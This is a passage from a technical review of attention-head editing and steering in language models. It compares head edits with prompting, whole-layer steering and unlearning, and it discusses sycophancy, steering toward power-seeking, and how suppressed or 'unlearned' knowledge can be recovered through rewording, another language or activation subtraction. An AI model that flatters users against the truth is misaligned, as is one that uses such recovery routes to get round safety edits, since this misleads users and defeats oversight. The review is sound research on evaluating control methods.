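Automatic scores can miss false text that is fluent and contains no keywords, such as the captions that turned two people into one. They can also miss a concept expressed in other words. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the outputs, preferably without knowing which edit produced which text. The sample needs to be large enough to find rare errors. If a reader checks 100 captions and finds no false statements, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

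A language model can judge far more outputs than a person can, but the tester must let it answer "none of these" or "incoherent". Kadir and Sonntag note that the judge in the *Gaze Heads* code always had to pick a panel, so even nonsense was counted as describing one. Their own test uses the probabilities of lettered answers, so it needs no judge and is exactly repeatable, but it doesn't measure what an edit does to free text.

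### Twelve ways of finding visual heads

Kadir and Sonntag studied how the choices inside a selection rule affect the heads it finds. They tested rules that look for heads attending to the part of an image a question is about. Each rule uses the score

score = average over examples of (1/|Q|) Σ_(i∈Q) Σ_(j∈T) A_ij

where A_ij is the head's attention from position i to image token j, T is the set of tokens in the relevant region, and Q is the set of positions whose attention the rule reads. They varied three choices in Qwen3-VL-8B. The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck."). Q was the last prompt token, the words of the question or the words of the generated answer. The images were strips of comic panels or strips of photographs. Combining these choices gave twelve rules, and each selected 100 heads.

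Which heads are identified as a model's visual heads depends heavily on how researchers look for them. Two random halves of the same data gave sets that shared 96 to 99 of their 100 heads, but changing the images left a median of 84 heads in common, changing the question left 55, and changing Q left 49.

The table gives the results of the steering and masking tests. The steering score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the right photograph in the grid minus the probability when they attend to a wrong one. The masking score is the drop in that probability when the heads cannot attend to the image, minus the drop when the image is unrelated to the question. Each cell gives the score for heads found with comics, then the score for heads found with photographs.

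| Question | Attention read from | Masking | Steering | Steering, average of 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last prompt token | −0.009, −0.002 | −0.003, 0.159 | −0.039, 0.092 |
| Position | Question | 0.043, 0.036 | 0.139, 0.169 | 0.061, −0.056 |
| Position | Answer | 0.017, 0.038 | 0.033, 0.073 | −0.079, 0.025 |
| Object | Last prompt token | 0.002, −0.002 | −0.303, −0.132 | 0.303, 0.257 |
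| Object | Question | 0.116, 0.126 | 0.173, 0.148 | −0.086, 0.147 |
| Object | Answer | 0.030, 0.010 | 0.078, 0.102 | 0.173, 0.084 |

Masking the heads chosen by attention from the question words had a larger effect than masking any of the 20 random sets. For the two strongest rules, Kadir and Sonntag repeated the comparison with 250 random sets, and the effect of masking the selected heads was 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. Only these two results remained significant after correction for twelve tests. The other ten could not have reached significance, however large the effect, because a comparison with 20 random sets cannot produce a small enough p-value.

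Masking 100 of these heads lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to about 0.88. The model usually still answered correctly, so the paper's "necessary" is too strong a word for this result. A harder test hid only the relevant photograph from the heads. For heads found from question or answer words, this had 25% to 53% of the effect of greying out the photograph for the whole model.

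#### What went wrong with the controls

*Gaze Heads* and *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) each compared their heads with only one random set, which Kadir and Sonntag criticise. In Kadir and Sonntag's tests on eleven other steering tasks, a layer-matched random set achieved 73% of the effect of heads chosen with the *Gaze Heads* score. However, they also used only one random set per selection for these tasks and for their tests on eight benchmarks unrelated to the data used to select the heads, so those results have the same weakness.

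Their unrelated-image control had another flaw. Subtracting the drop in performance on unrelated images was meant to cancel out general damage, but the unedited model was already guessing on those questions. It gave the correct one of four answers a probability of 0.217, which damage could hardly lower further. They therefore tested sets of heads chosen to cause general damage, such as every head in three neighbouring layers or 400 random heads. None of these sets scored above 0.025 in the masking test, compared with 0.125 for the selected heads. They also added questions that the model could answer from text alone. Blocking attention to the text lowered performance on these questions by 0.23 to 0.78 for every set except one, so damage was measurable on them. Blocking the selected heads' attention to the image did not change performance on these questions.

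Some visual questions could be answered without the image. On 40 grid questions built from MathVista, a collection of mathematical problems with pictures, accuracy was 0.825 with the real image and 0.850 with a blank grey one. In the test that hid a single photograph, two sets of heads beat all 100 random sets with effects of just 0.004 and 0.001, out of a possible 0.716. The random results were so close to zero that even a trivial effect ranked first. A tester should therefore report the size of an effect beside its p-value.

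The steering result may also depend on the strength of the edit. In the main test, Kadir and Sonntag added 10,000 to the raw attention scores of the chosen region. Under their formula, this leaves a head almost no attention for anything else, including the words of the question, which may be why the results were so erratic. In a pilot with a strength of 3, the two sets with the strongest masking effects scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Heads found in comics with the *Gaze Heads* score also beat all five of their random sets, scoring 0.308 against an average of −0.134. Five draws are too few to be sure, but selected heads may fail to steer better than random ones only when the edit is extreme.

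The masking effect of the strongest photograph-based rule was smaller in two other models (0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B), but in both it was larger than the effect of any of the 20 random sets. On the eight unrelated benchmarks, all 25 sets of heads found from question or answer words in five models had a larger effect than the single random set each was compared with. Heads found from the last prompt token mostly had little effect, but in Qwen3.5-9B their effect was 0.223, about as large as that of the other sets.

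### Heads that steer the wrong way

An edit can also fail by doing the opposite of what the selection rule predicts. Torop and colleagues looked for such cases in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, using five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, myopia (a preference for immediate rewards) and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction). Each head's steering vector was the difference between its average outputs with and without the concept. They kept heads whose vectors separated examples with the concept from those without it well, then added positive and negative multiples of each vector to the head's output.

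For some heads, adding the vector consistently weakened the concept and subtracting it strengthened the concept, the opposite of the expected effect. One head in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97, meaning that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it 97% of the time. Yet the model showed steadily less wealth-seeking as the researchers added more of the vector.

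Torop and colleagues found three such vectors for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, 45 in total, and confirmed the pattern on test questions. These numbers don't show how common inverted vectors are, because the researchers picked the three strongest cases in each combination and did not report the share of all heads that behave this way.

Their method for predicting the direction examines how later heads respond:

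1. Add different multiples of the vector to the head while the model reads a question.
2. In each later head that also detects the concept, measure how far the output moves along that head's own concept vector, relative to its normal variation.
3. Fit a line to this movement as the strength increases, and average the slopes over the later heads.

A positive average means that the later heads respond as if the concept were present, and a negative one as if it were absent. The sign correctly classified 81% of 90 vectors, half of them inverted. Because the method needs no generated text, testing one strength setting on the corrigibility questions in Gemma took 3 seconds, compared with almost 3 minutes to generate answers.

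Torop and colleagues then used it to correct Inference-Time Intervention, reversing the edit for heads with a negative average. This improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments, and all three exceptions were in Qwen. Gemma's truthfulness started at 0.71. The uncorrected edit left it unchanged when meant to increase it, and raised it to 0.75 when meant to reduce it. The corrected edits raised it to 0.82 and reduced it to 0.65. They do not compare this with reversing the edit for randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from identifying the right ones.

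The study adds vectors instead of rescaling outputs, but rescaling can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of "pink", which causes a later head to subtract 3. Amplifying the first head would then make "pink" less likely, even though its direct contribution is positive. Checking the sign of the direct contribution would identify a head that writes the opposite of a colour, but it wouldn't reveal this problem. Setting α to 0 and then to 2 for each selected head, and counting colour words each time, would reveal it.

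### Heads with several functions

A head that writes colour words may also write other things. If the colour list explains 40% of the head's output, measured as a share of squared length, then inverting the head also reverses the other 60%, which lies outside the space of those words. Some of that 60% may not affect the model's answers, but only off-target tests can show whether it does.

A head's role can also change with the state of the other heads. When Nam and colleagues fitted their gates to syntax problems ten times, 68.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B helped the predictions in at least one run, and 59.2% harmed them in at least one. These shares add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads must have done both. Some of this may be noise in the fitting, but if roles do shift, two edits that are harmless alone may interact, so it is worth testing them together, for example when suppressing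 both colours and offensive words.

### When the rest of the model compensates

Self-repair can weaken the effect of a head edit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so could teach it to cope with missing parts. They also found that late MLP blocks tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If a removed head had been raising that score, these blocks may lower it less, which would look like compensation.

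In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda measured the effect for single heads. Let DE be a head's direct contribution to a token's score, and Δ the actual change in that score when they replace the head's output with its output from another prompt. If nothing compensated, Δ would be about −DE. The amount of repair is therefore approximately

repair = Δ + DE

The measurement covered the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effects. Many heads in later layers showed partial repair, across models of different sizes and families.

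Compensation can hide important heads from one-at-a-time tests. It can also make an edit seem weak until the edit includes enough heads, so a sweep over k is a better test than a single small edit. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies a related ability, recovery from corrupted input, by making 4, 6 or all 8 heads in a layer spread their attention evenly over the preceding text. Recovering from a corrupted prompt differs from replacing a missing head, so the older studies are more direct evidence on self-repair.

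### Finding information and finding where to edit

The part of a model that carries some information is not always the best place to change that information. Kadir and Sonntag cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) for this point. The paper compares methods for locating knowledge in language models with methods for editing it.

In their own results, forcing the heads with the largest masking effect (0.126) to attend to a different photograph steered the model no better than doing the same to random heads (0.148 against an average of 0.147). The model made some use of these heads, but other heads could still attend to the whole grid and may have supplied the same information. Conversely, a head that normally contributes nothing to an answer may still change it if an edit makes the head write a large enough vector. A method that finds where a concept is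 present therefore only identifies candidates for editing, and each still needs testing with the edit itself.

### How far a successful edit is causal evidence

A defender of head editing can reply that a successful edit is itself such a test. Unlike a ranking by words or cosines, an edit shows what happens when the heads are changed. If it also passes the checks above, it is causal evidence that the heads' outputs affect the concept. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, inverting 8 selected heads left 0.27 of the colour words and a CIDEr of 0.96, while the random sets had medians of 1.09 and 0.99. That difference is hard to explain unless the selected heads influence how often this model writes colour words in captions.

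This reply is right, but the evidence covers only the edit and the kinds of output tested. It doesn't show that the unedited model relies on these heads, because inverting their outputs actively suppresses colour words instead of only removing the heads' contribution. Setting α to 0, or replacing each head's output with its average, tests reliance better, though compensation by other parts of the model can hide the effect. The result also doesn't show that these are the only heads that would work, or that the model no longer represents the colour internally. Someone who only wants fewer colour words in captions can ignore these questions, but still needs to know whether the edit works on other kinds of image and prompt.

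## Head edits compared with prompting and whole-layer steering

Someone who wants captions without colours can write "do not mention colours" in the prompt instead of editing attention heads. Other alternatives are adding a steering vector to the whole residual stream, steering a feature of a sparse autoencoder, and fine-tuning. Researchers have directly compared several of these methods, but the head-level methods they tested mostly add vectors to heads instead of rescaling them.

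### Four other tools

Prompting puts the request into the input as ordinary tokens. Attention then carries their effect through the layers and to later positions, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes. Prompting requires no data and no access to the model's internals, so it is often the only option for a model offered as an online service. However, the model has to process the extra tokens in every request, and it may not do what the prompt asks.

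Whole-layer steering adds a multiple of a concept vector to the whole residual stream at one or more layers. A common version, contrastive activation addition (CAA), computes the vector by averaging the difference in activations over hundreds of matched multiple-choice pairs, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

A researcher using a sparse autoencoder looks up a ready-made direction by its label and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) leaves this method out of its analysis, citing earlier evidence that these directions steer less well than other vectors and can harm a model's abilities. In Su and colleagues' French experiment, inverting five heads worked slightly better than steering with the autoencoder direction used to find them.

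Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the desired responses. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only small added matrices, which the user can later remove or merge into the weights. Fine-tuning can also cause unintended changes in behaviour. When Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B towards behaviours such as power-seeking, the model's average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75% to 29%.

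| Tool | Data | Access | Cost at run time | Precision | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | The prompt | Extra tokens in every request | Can state exceptions, but the model may ignore them | Delete the instruction |
| Steering vector | Roughly a hundred to several hundred examples | Activations | One vector addition per edited layer | Affects everything later layers compute | Stop adding it |
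| Autoencoder feature | A trained, labelled autoencoder | Activations | One vector addition per edited layer | Depends on what the feature really represents | Stop adding it |
| Fine-tuning | Example responses | Weights, and hardware for training | None once merged | Can affect any behaviour | Restore the old weights |
| Rescaling heads | A word list with some prompts, or about a hundred examples | Activations or weights | None if stored in the weights | Changes few heads, but everything they write | Set α back to 1 |

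A user who stores a head edit in the weights can reverse it by dividing the same entries by α. An edit with α = 0 sets those entries to zero, so reversing it requires a saved copy of the original weights.

### Prompting beat internal steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and internal steering on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The model had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its response to an unrelated instruction. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. The trained steering methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

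A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single low rating reduces it sharply. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. The table shows steering scores averaged over two settings per model, and detection as the AUC for recognising text that contains the concept.

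| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | — |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | — | — |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | — |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Probe direction | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

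Prompting had the best average score, even though the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths for each steering vector and made only one attempt with the prompt. Its lead was much larger in the bigger model, which presumably follows instructions better. The probe direction detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering. This is further evidence that detecting a concept in a model's activations is different from controlling it.

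This result is a reason for caution about head editing, but it isn't conclusive. All the internal methods in AxBench edit the residual stream, and the benchmark only tests adding a concept, whereas many head edits suppress one. Its tests for side effects also cover only instruction following and fluency, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that autoencoder features come close to LoRA on AxBench when researchers use labelled examples to select and label them. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a typical steering vector does not vary this way. They trained small models to set the steering strength at each token, and their method compared favourably with prompting on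 AxBench. The effect of rescaling a head also varies by token, because rescaling multiplies the head's output at each token.

Whole-layer steering also depends heavily on how researchers compute the vector. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tried to make Llama-3.1-8B express 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. They first took the vectors from one of four formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. One token worked for 75% of the fears, compared with 9% to 12% for the other three, but it did worst for moods. Choosing the token separately for each layer, according to how strongly it attended to the words naming the concept, raised overall success to 78%, from 49% with the fixed token used in an earlier method. Also changing the training labels and the choice of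 layers raised success to about 95%. A head edit may therefore outperform a whole-layer vector only because the vector was poorly computed.

### Steering three heads instead of the whole stream

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, argue that steering the residual stream makes text incoherent because the vector contains much more than the intended trait. Suppose v(x) is the average of a component's output x under a prompt that asks for a trait, minus its average under a neutral prompt. Since the residual stream is a sum, so is its vector:

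v(stream) = v(token vectors) + Σ v(heads) + Σ v(MLP blocks)

The sums run over all heads and MLP blocks up to that layer, so adding a multiple of v(stream) amplifies every difference between the two sets of responses, including differences in topic or length. Adding the vectors of only three heads leaves out most of those terms. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the quality of the steered text and not from measuring the unwanted terms.

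The researchers studied six traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness. They located the heads in three steps.

1. Compute v from five pairs of system prompts and 20 questions, at the inputs and outputs of every attention and MLP block.
2. Find the attention layer after which the direction of v(stream) changes sharply and then stays nearly constant. This was usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama.
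3. Score each head in that layer by the dot product of its own vector with the vector of the whole attention output.

In each model, the same three heads scored highly for all six traits. These heads, which the researchers call Style Modulation Heads, make up about 0.4% of the heads in Qwen and 0.3% in Llama.

To measure coherence, they had GPT-4.1-mini rate responses from 0 to 100 for clarity and for the absence of confusion and hallucination. They chose this measure because standard tests didn't detect the damage. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of its original value even when the text had become incoherent, and perplexity didn't reliably track the loss of coherence. Tallini and colleagues used these two tests as safeguards when they tuned LocUS, so their edited models may have lost coherence without their noticing. The rating is unsuitable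 for the hallucination trait because responses that hallucinate lose coherence points by definition.

Izawa and colleagues summarised each trade-off in one number:

score = average, over coherence levels c from 80 upwards, of the best trait score reached with coherence of at least c

The upper limit is the highest coherence that all the compared methods reached. For suppression, a higher score evidently means the edit removed more of the trait. The table gives five of the 24 comparisons.

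| Where the vector is added | More humour, Qwen | More helplessness, Llama | More hallucination, Llama | Less humour, Llama | Less helplessness, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP block | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 | 40.7 | 63.6 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| Output of the attention block | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 | 89.1 | 95.3 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

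Editing the three heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama, where steering the residual stream after attention was better for increasing evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Much of the apparent advantage of editing heads depends on which whole-stream edit is the baseline. For reducing humour in Llama, moving the edit from after the MLP block to after attention raised the score by 53 points, and restricting it to three heads added only 6 more. For increasing humour in Qwen, however, editing the heads scored twice as high as the next best method.

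An experiment closer to rescaling zeroed the heads that contributed most in Qwen, while the system prompt told the model to adopt a trait. The trait score fell sharply, and coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed stable. Zeroing random heads did not reduce the trait score. Removing a few heads can therefore largely cancel an explicit instruction, which makes head edits useful when the prompt causes the unwanted behaviour.

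Editing three heads may not be enough in some models. Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several attention layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suggest that larger models may spread the same function more widely, though these two models also differ from the first two in design.

### Sycophancy, with a prompt in the comparison

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) included a system prompt in their comparison. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then challenged each answer with a remark such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect after the challenge.

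Probes were trained on the heads, the MLP blocks and the residual stream, and the activations were then pushed away from the direction that indicated sycophancy. The system prompt told the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly with incorrect statements. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Gemma: first answer correct | Gemma: second answer correct | Gemma: sycophancy | Llama: first answer correct | Llama: second answer correct | Llama: sycophancy |
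|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| System prompt | 62.8 | 48.1 | 40.7 | 58.5 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, heads | 50.0 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Random direction, MLP | 54.2 | 45.1 | 42.6 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
| Probe direction, heads | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, MLP | 50.0 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
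| Probe direction, residual stream | 51.8 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 52.4 | 39.0 | 44.2 |

Steering the heads gave the lowest sycophancy rate in both models, but the test was small. Nearly all the percentages fit a set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the set was that size, steering Gemma's heads reduced the reversals from 35 of 86 correct answers to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. The drop in Llama, from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, is unlikely to be chance, although a random push on the heads also lowered the rate by 9 points.

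The prompt looks better if the aim is correct answers. It raised the accuracy of first answers by 7 to 10 points, while steering the heads barely changed that accuracy. For second answers in Llama, the two methods differ by about two questions. The comparison also gives the heads an advantage, because the researchers searched over the number of heads and the strength of the edit but report only one wording of the prompt. An instruction to keep a correct answer unless the user offers new evidence would have addressed the problem more directly.

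On two other question sets, the edited heads had a lower sycophancy rate than the prompt in three of four cases.

| Method | Gemma, MMLU | Gemma, ARC | Llama, MMLU | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 52.4 | 63.9 | 53.4 |
| System prompt | 52.1 | 53.8 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Random direction, heads | 53.8 | 52.6 | 61.9 | 51.8 |
| Probe direction, heads | 44.4 | 51.5 | 58.8 | 46.7 |

The comparison between heads and the residual stream may also understate how well whole-layer steering can work, because it steered along a probe's direction. The probe on Gemma's residual stream recognised sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy, but steering along its direction did almost nothing. Probe directions steered badly in AxBench too, where the difference of averages scored more than twice as high.

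Editing more MLP layers did not help in Llama. With the strength fixed at −10, editing one layer raised second-answer accuracy from 37.2% to 41.5%, but editing four lowered it to 36.0% and cut first-answer accuracy from 51.8% to 41.5%.

### How a steering vector diverts attention

Luo and colleagues studied one way in which steering damages other abilities. A head computes its raw attention score for an earlier token j as the dot product of the current query q with that token's key k_j, divided by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. Adding a steering vector r to the query with strength λ changes the score to

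new score = (q · k_j)/√d + λ (r · k_j)/√d

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so steering affects a head's attention only if it changes the differences between token scores. Suppose a head gives a price token a score of 2 and a filler word a score of 0, so they receive 88% and 12% of its attention. If steering lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1, each token gets 50%, and the head takes in much less information about the price.

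When the researchers steered the queries in Llama-3.1-8B towards power-seeking, the model's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems fell from 75% to 53%, and 11% of its responses wrongly claimed that information was missing. Given a problem that stated the price of a pizza delivery as $15, the steered model replied that the cost was not provided.

Their correction, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), protects the tokens that normally receive most of a head's attention.

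1. Run the unedited model on 4,000 ordinary questions and find, for each head, the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of its attention.
2. Compare the keys of these tokens with the keys of the rest, and find the main directions in which they differ.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vectors of the 20% of heads most likely to divert attention away from the important tokens. The other heads keep their original vectors.

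On the same 100 problems, SKOP kept accuracy at 70% and reduced false claims of missing information to 1%. Its power-seeking score, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 2.43, compared with 2.50 for ordinary query steering and 1.15 without steering.

#### Whether head edits avoid the problem

Editing a head's output cannot change which tokens that head attends to from the current token, because the head has already computed its attention weights. This casts doubt on Genadi and colleagues' suggestion that their edit works by reducing attention to the user's disagreement. But the edit does change the residual stream, which heads in later layers use to compute their queries and keys. Head edits can thus divert attention in later layers, as can steering the residual stream.

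In the main comparison by Luo and colleagues, steering head outputs was about as harmful as steering queries. They applied Inference-Time Intervention to all heads instead of a selected few, and chose the strength that steered best, regardless of how much harm it did. The last column shows the average accuracy on four tests of instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Edited vectors | Power-seeking (1–4) | TruthfulQA score | Average on other tests |
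|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 1.83 | 46.1 | 60% |
| CAA | Residual stream | 2.49 | 76.8 | 20% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | Outputs of all heads | 2.59 | 66.8 | 26% |
| Query steering | Queries of all heads | 2.55 | 66.1 | 27% |
| SKOP | Queries of all heads, corrected in 20% | 2.51 | 65.9 | 55% |

Editing fewer heads does not guarantee less damage, because which heads are edited can matter more than how many. In a separate test of query steering, steering only the riskiest 20% of heads lowered average accuracy on common sense and mathematics from 72.9% to 43.8%, while steering the other 80% lowered it only to 56.6%. Steering the larger group also improved the TruthfulQA score more.

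Rescaling a few heads probably diverts less attention than these edits, because it changes much less of the stream. But Luo and colleagues did not test rescaling, and they leave the analysis of other kinds of edit to future work. When they steered queries to make Llama put its answers in quotation marks, its accuracy at finding a fact in a long text fell from 99.5% at about 1,000 tokens to 72.6% at 16,000, where the unedited model still reached 97.8%. A long document would be a sensible test for rescaling too, because short captions or trivia questions could easily miss this kind of damage.

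### Rescaling against a good prompt

No study found so far compares rescaling heads with a well-written prompt on the same task. *RealControlBench* (2026) includes prompting, CAA, autoencoder steering and Inference-Time Intervention among its eight baselines, but Inference-Time Intervention is its only head-level method, and it adds a vector to head outputs instead of rescaling them.

*Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) uses rescaling, after fine-tuning failed to change a model's behavioural tendencies without damaging the content of its answers. The researchers multiplied the outputs of selected heads by a factor below 1 in two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5-0.8B. According to the paper's title, the project was a negative result. In Qwen, the selected heads seemed to distinguish right responses from wrong ones, but their average outputs for the two groups were nearly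 parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.998. Rescaling shrinks such vectors in almost the same way, so it could do little to favour one group over the other.

The missing comparison with prompting would be easy to run on the captions of Basile and colleagues. A researcher could add "do not mention colours" to the caption prompt, use the same photographs and count the same words. A fair test would try several wordings of the instruction on separate photographs, since head edits also get a search over k and α. The comparison would be even simpler for the toxicity experiment, where removing the instruction not to say anything nice from the RealToxicityPrompts test might have reduced toxicity as much as inverting 32 heads did.

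Until someone runs these tests, it makes sense to try a prompt first. Head editing is worth the effort if the model does not follow the instruction, if the prompt itself contains a request for the unwanted behaviour, or if the extra tokens cost too much over many requests. It also requires access to the model's weights or activations, and it suits concepts that appear in a recognisable set of words or a consistent style. A prompt is better for a rule with exceptions, such as leaving out colours unless the user asks about them, because a fixed α applies to every request.

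## What head edits mean for controlling a model

Head editing appeals as a way to control models as much for its convenience as for its strength. Basile and colleagues say attention layers have an "interpretable and controllable structure" that offers simple tools for editing large models. Their method needs no training, a user can read the words a head writes before deciding to edit it, and the edit is easy to undo. Editing the same heads can either suppress or enhance a concept. *Gaze Heads* calls such edits "practical inference-time levers" because a user can apply them while the model runs. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* adds that removing a head is a causal test of what it does.

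The experiments support each of these points for at least some edits. But controlling a model usually also requires that the edit hold for untested prompts, affect behaviour as well as vocabulary, and work in the models people actually use.

### Saying less and knowing less

A model that no longer names a country may still encode which country is the right answer. After inverting Mistral-7B's country heads, Basile and colleagues did not rephrase or translate the trivia questions, or retrain the edited model, to see whether the answers came back. No study found so far reports these tests on a model edited by rescaling heads, so the best evidence comes from machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

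The survey *SoK* (2025) separates unlearning methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that only aim to stop the model from expressing it. Removal is hard, according to the survey, because it often means changing all of a model's weights. Head edits suppress expression and cannot delete knowledge. Inverting the same heads a second time restores the original model exactly, which is convenient but means the edited weights must still contain everything the model knew.

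*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, sets a much stricter standard. A model that has unlearned part of its training data should be nearly indistinguishable from one trained only on the rest, so it must also lose any ability that came from the forgotten part. An edit that removes colour words from captions and leaves everything else intact serves a different purpose.

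#### Asking in another language

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether forgetting in one language carries over to another. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions per author, in one of five languages. They then trained it to answer "I don't know" to questions about 1% of the authors, sometimes in a different language from the original facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the forgotten authors when the questions were in the language the model learned the facts in.

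| Language of the facts | Before unlearning | After unlearning in the same language | After unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 |

Unlearning in English left intact about half of the German and Turkish answers and nearly all of the Russian and Chinese ones. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this. After unlearning in English, the model that had learned the facts in German answered 3% of English questions correctly, down from 16%, but it could still answer about half of the German ones.

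Xiang and colleagues then looked for the forgotten facts inside the model. They took the model from before unlearning, made it unlearn a different group of authors, and recorded how its activations changed. This gave them a vector for unlearning in general, which could not contain the facts they wanted to recover. Subtracting it from the activations of the first unlearned model at three consecutive layers restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B.

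These estimates are deliberately high, because the researchers tuned the vector's strength on the same questions they used to measure recovery. The procedure is also unrealistic as an attack, because it requires the model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that model can ask it directly. But the result is strong evidence that much of the knowledge remained in the model after unlearning.

#### Rewording and retraining

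Simpler changes can also bring back answers. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) added an instruction to focus on the keywords of a question and recovered 30.7% to 54.4% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average, across six unlearning methods. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Suppression or Deletion* that most of 12 major unlearning methods for image classifiers left the information in intermediate layers, from which it could be restored. They point out that tests of a model's outputs cannot distinguish deletion from suppression.

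Later training can undo unlearning even if nobody intends it to. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless training data restored forgotten information when the two had similar sentence structures, even if their topics differed. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few related examples restored the knowledge but unrelated examples did not. The two results are compatible if the unrelated examples also had a different sentence structure. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) suggests that knowledge can return because unlearning can train some neurons to hide it while the neurons that store it stay intact.

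All these methods retrain the model, while head editing changes far less of it, so flipping the signs of 16 heads is unlikely to remove knowledge more thoroughly than training designed for that purpose. *MAAT* (2026) tried a stronger edit, pruning the attention layers of Llama 3.2-3B to make it forget. This suppressed the target knowledge but severely damaged the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

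The location of an edit also affects what information the model can still use. *SIEVE* (2026) compares two ways of making LLaVA-1.5-7B forget visual content. Suppressing the keys lowered its classification score on that content from 69.67 to 21.13, and suppressing the values lowered it to 20.06. The scores are almost identical, but suppressing the keys leaves the content in place, where a change in attention can pick it up again. Rescaling a head's output similarly leaves the information the head reads in the residual stream, where other heads can read it.

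The country edit would be easy to test directly. One could ask the edited Mistral the trivia questions in French, or have it choose between four lettered countries so that it never has to write a name. If it chose correctly, that would mean the edit had only suppressed the names.

### Rates and guarantees

Even the strongest toxicity edit in *Head Pursuit* left about half of the toxic responses on one set of prompts and two thirds on the other. Halving a rate is useful, but it helps less against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 1% of the time, and an edit reduces this to 0.5%. A user who submits the prompt 200 times gets at least one harmful answer with probability

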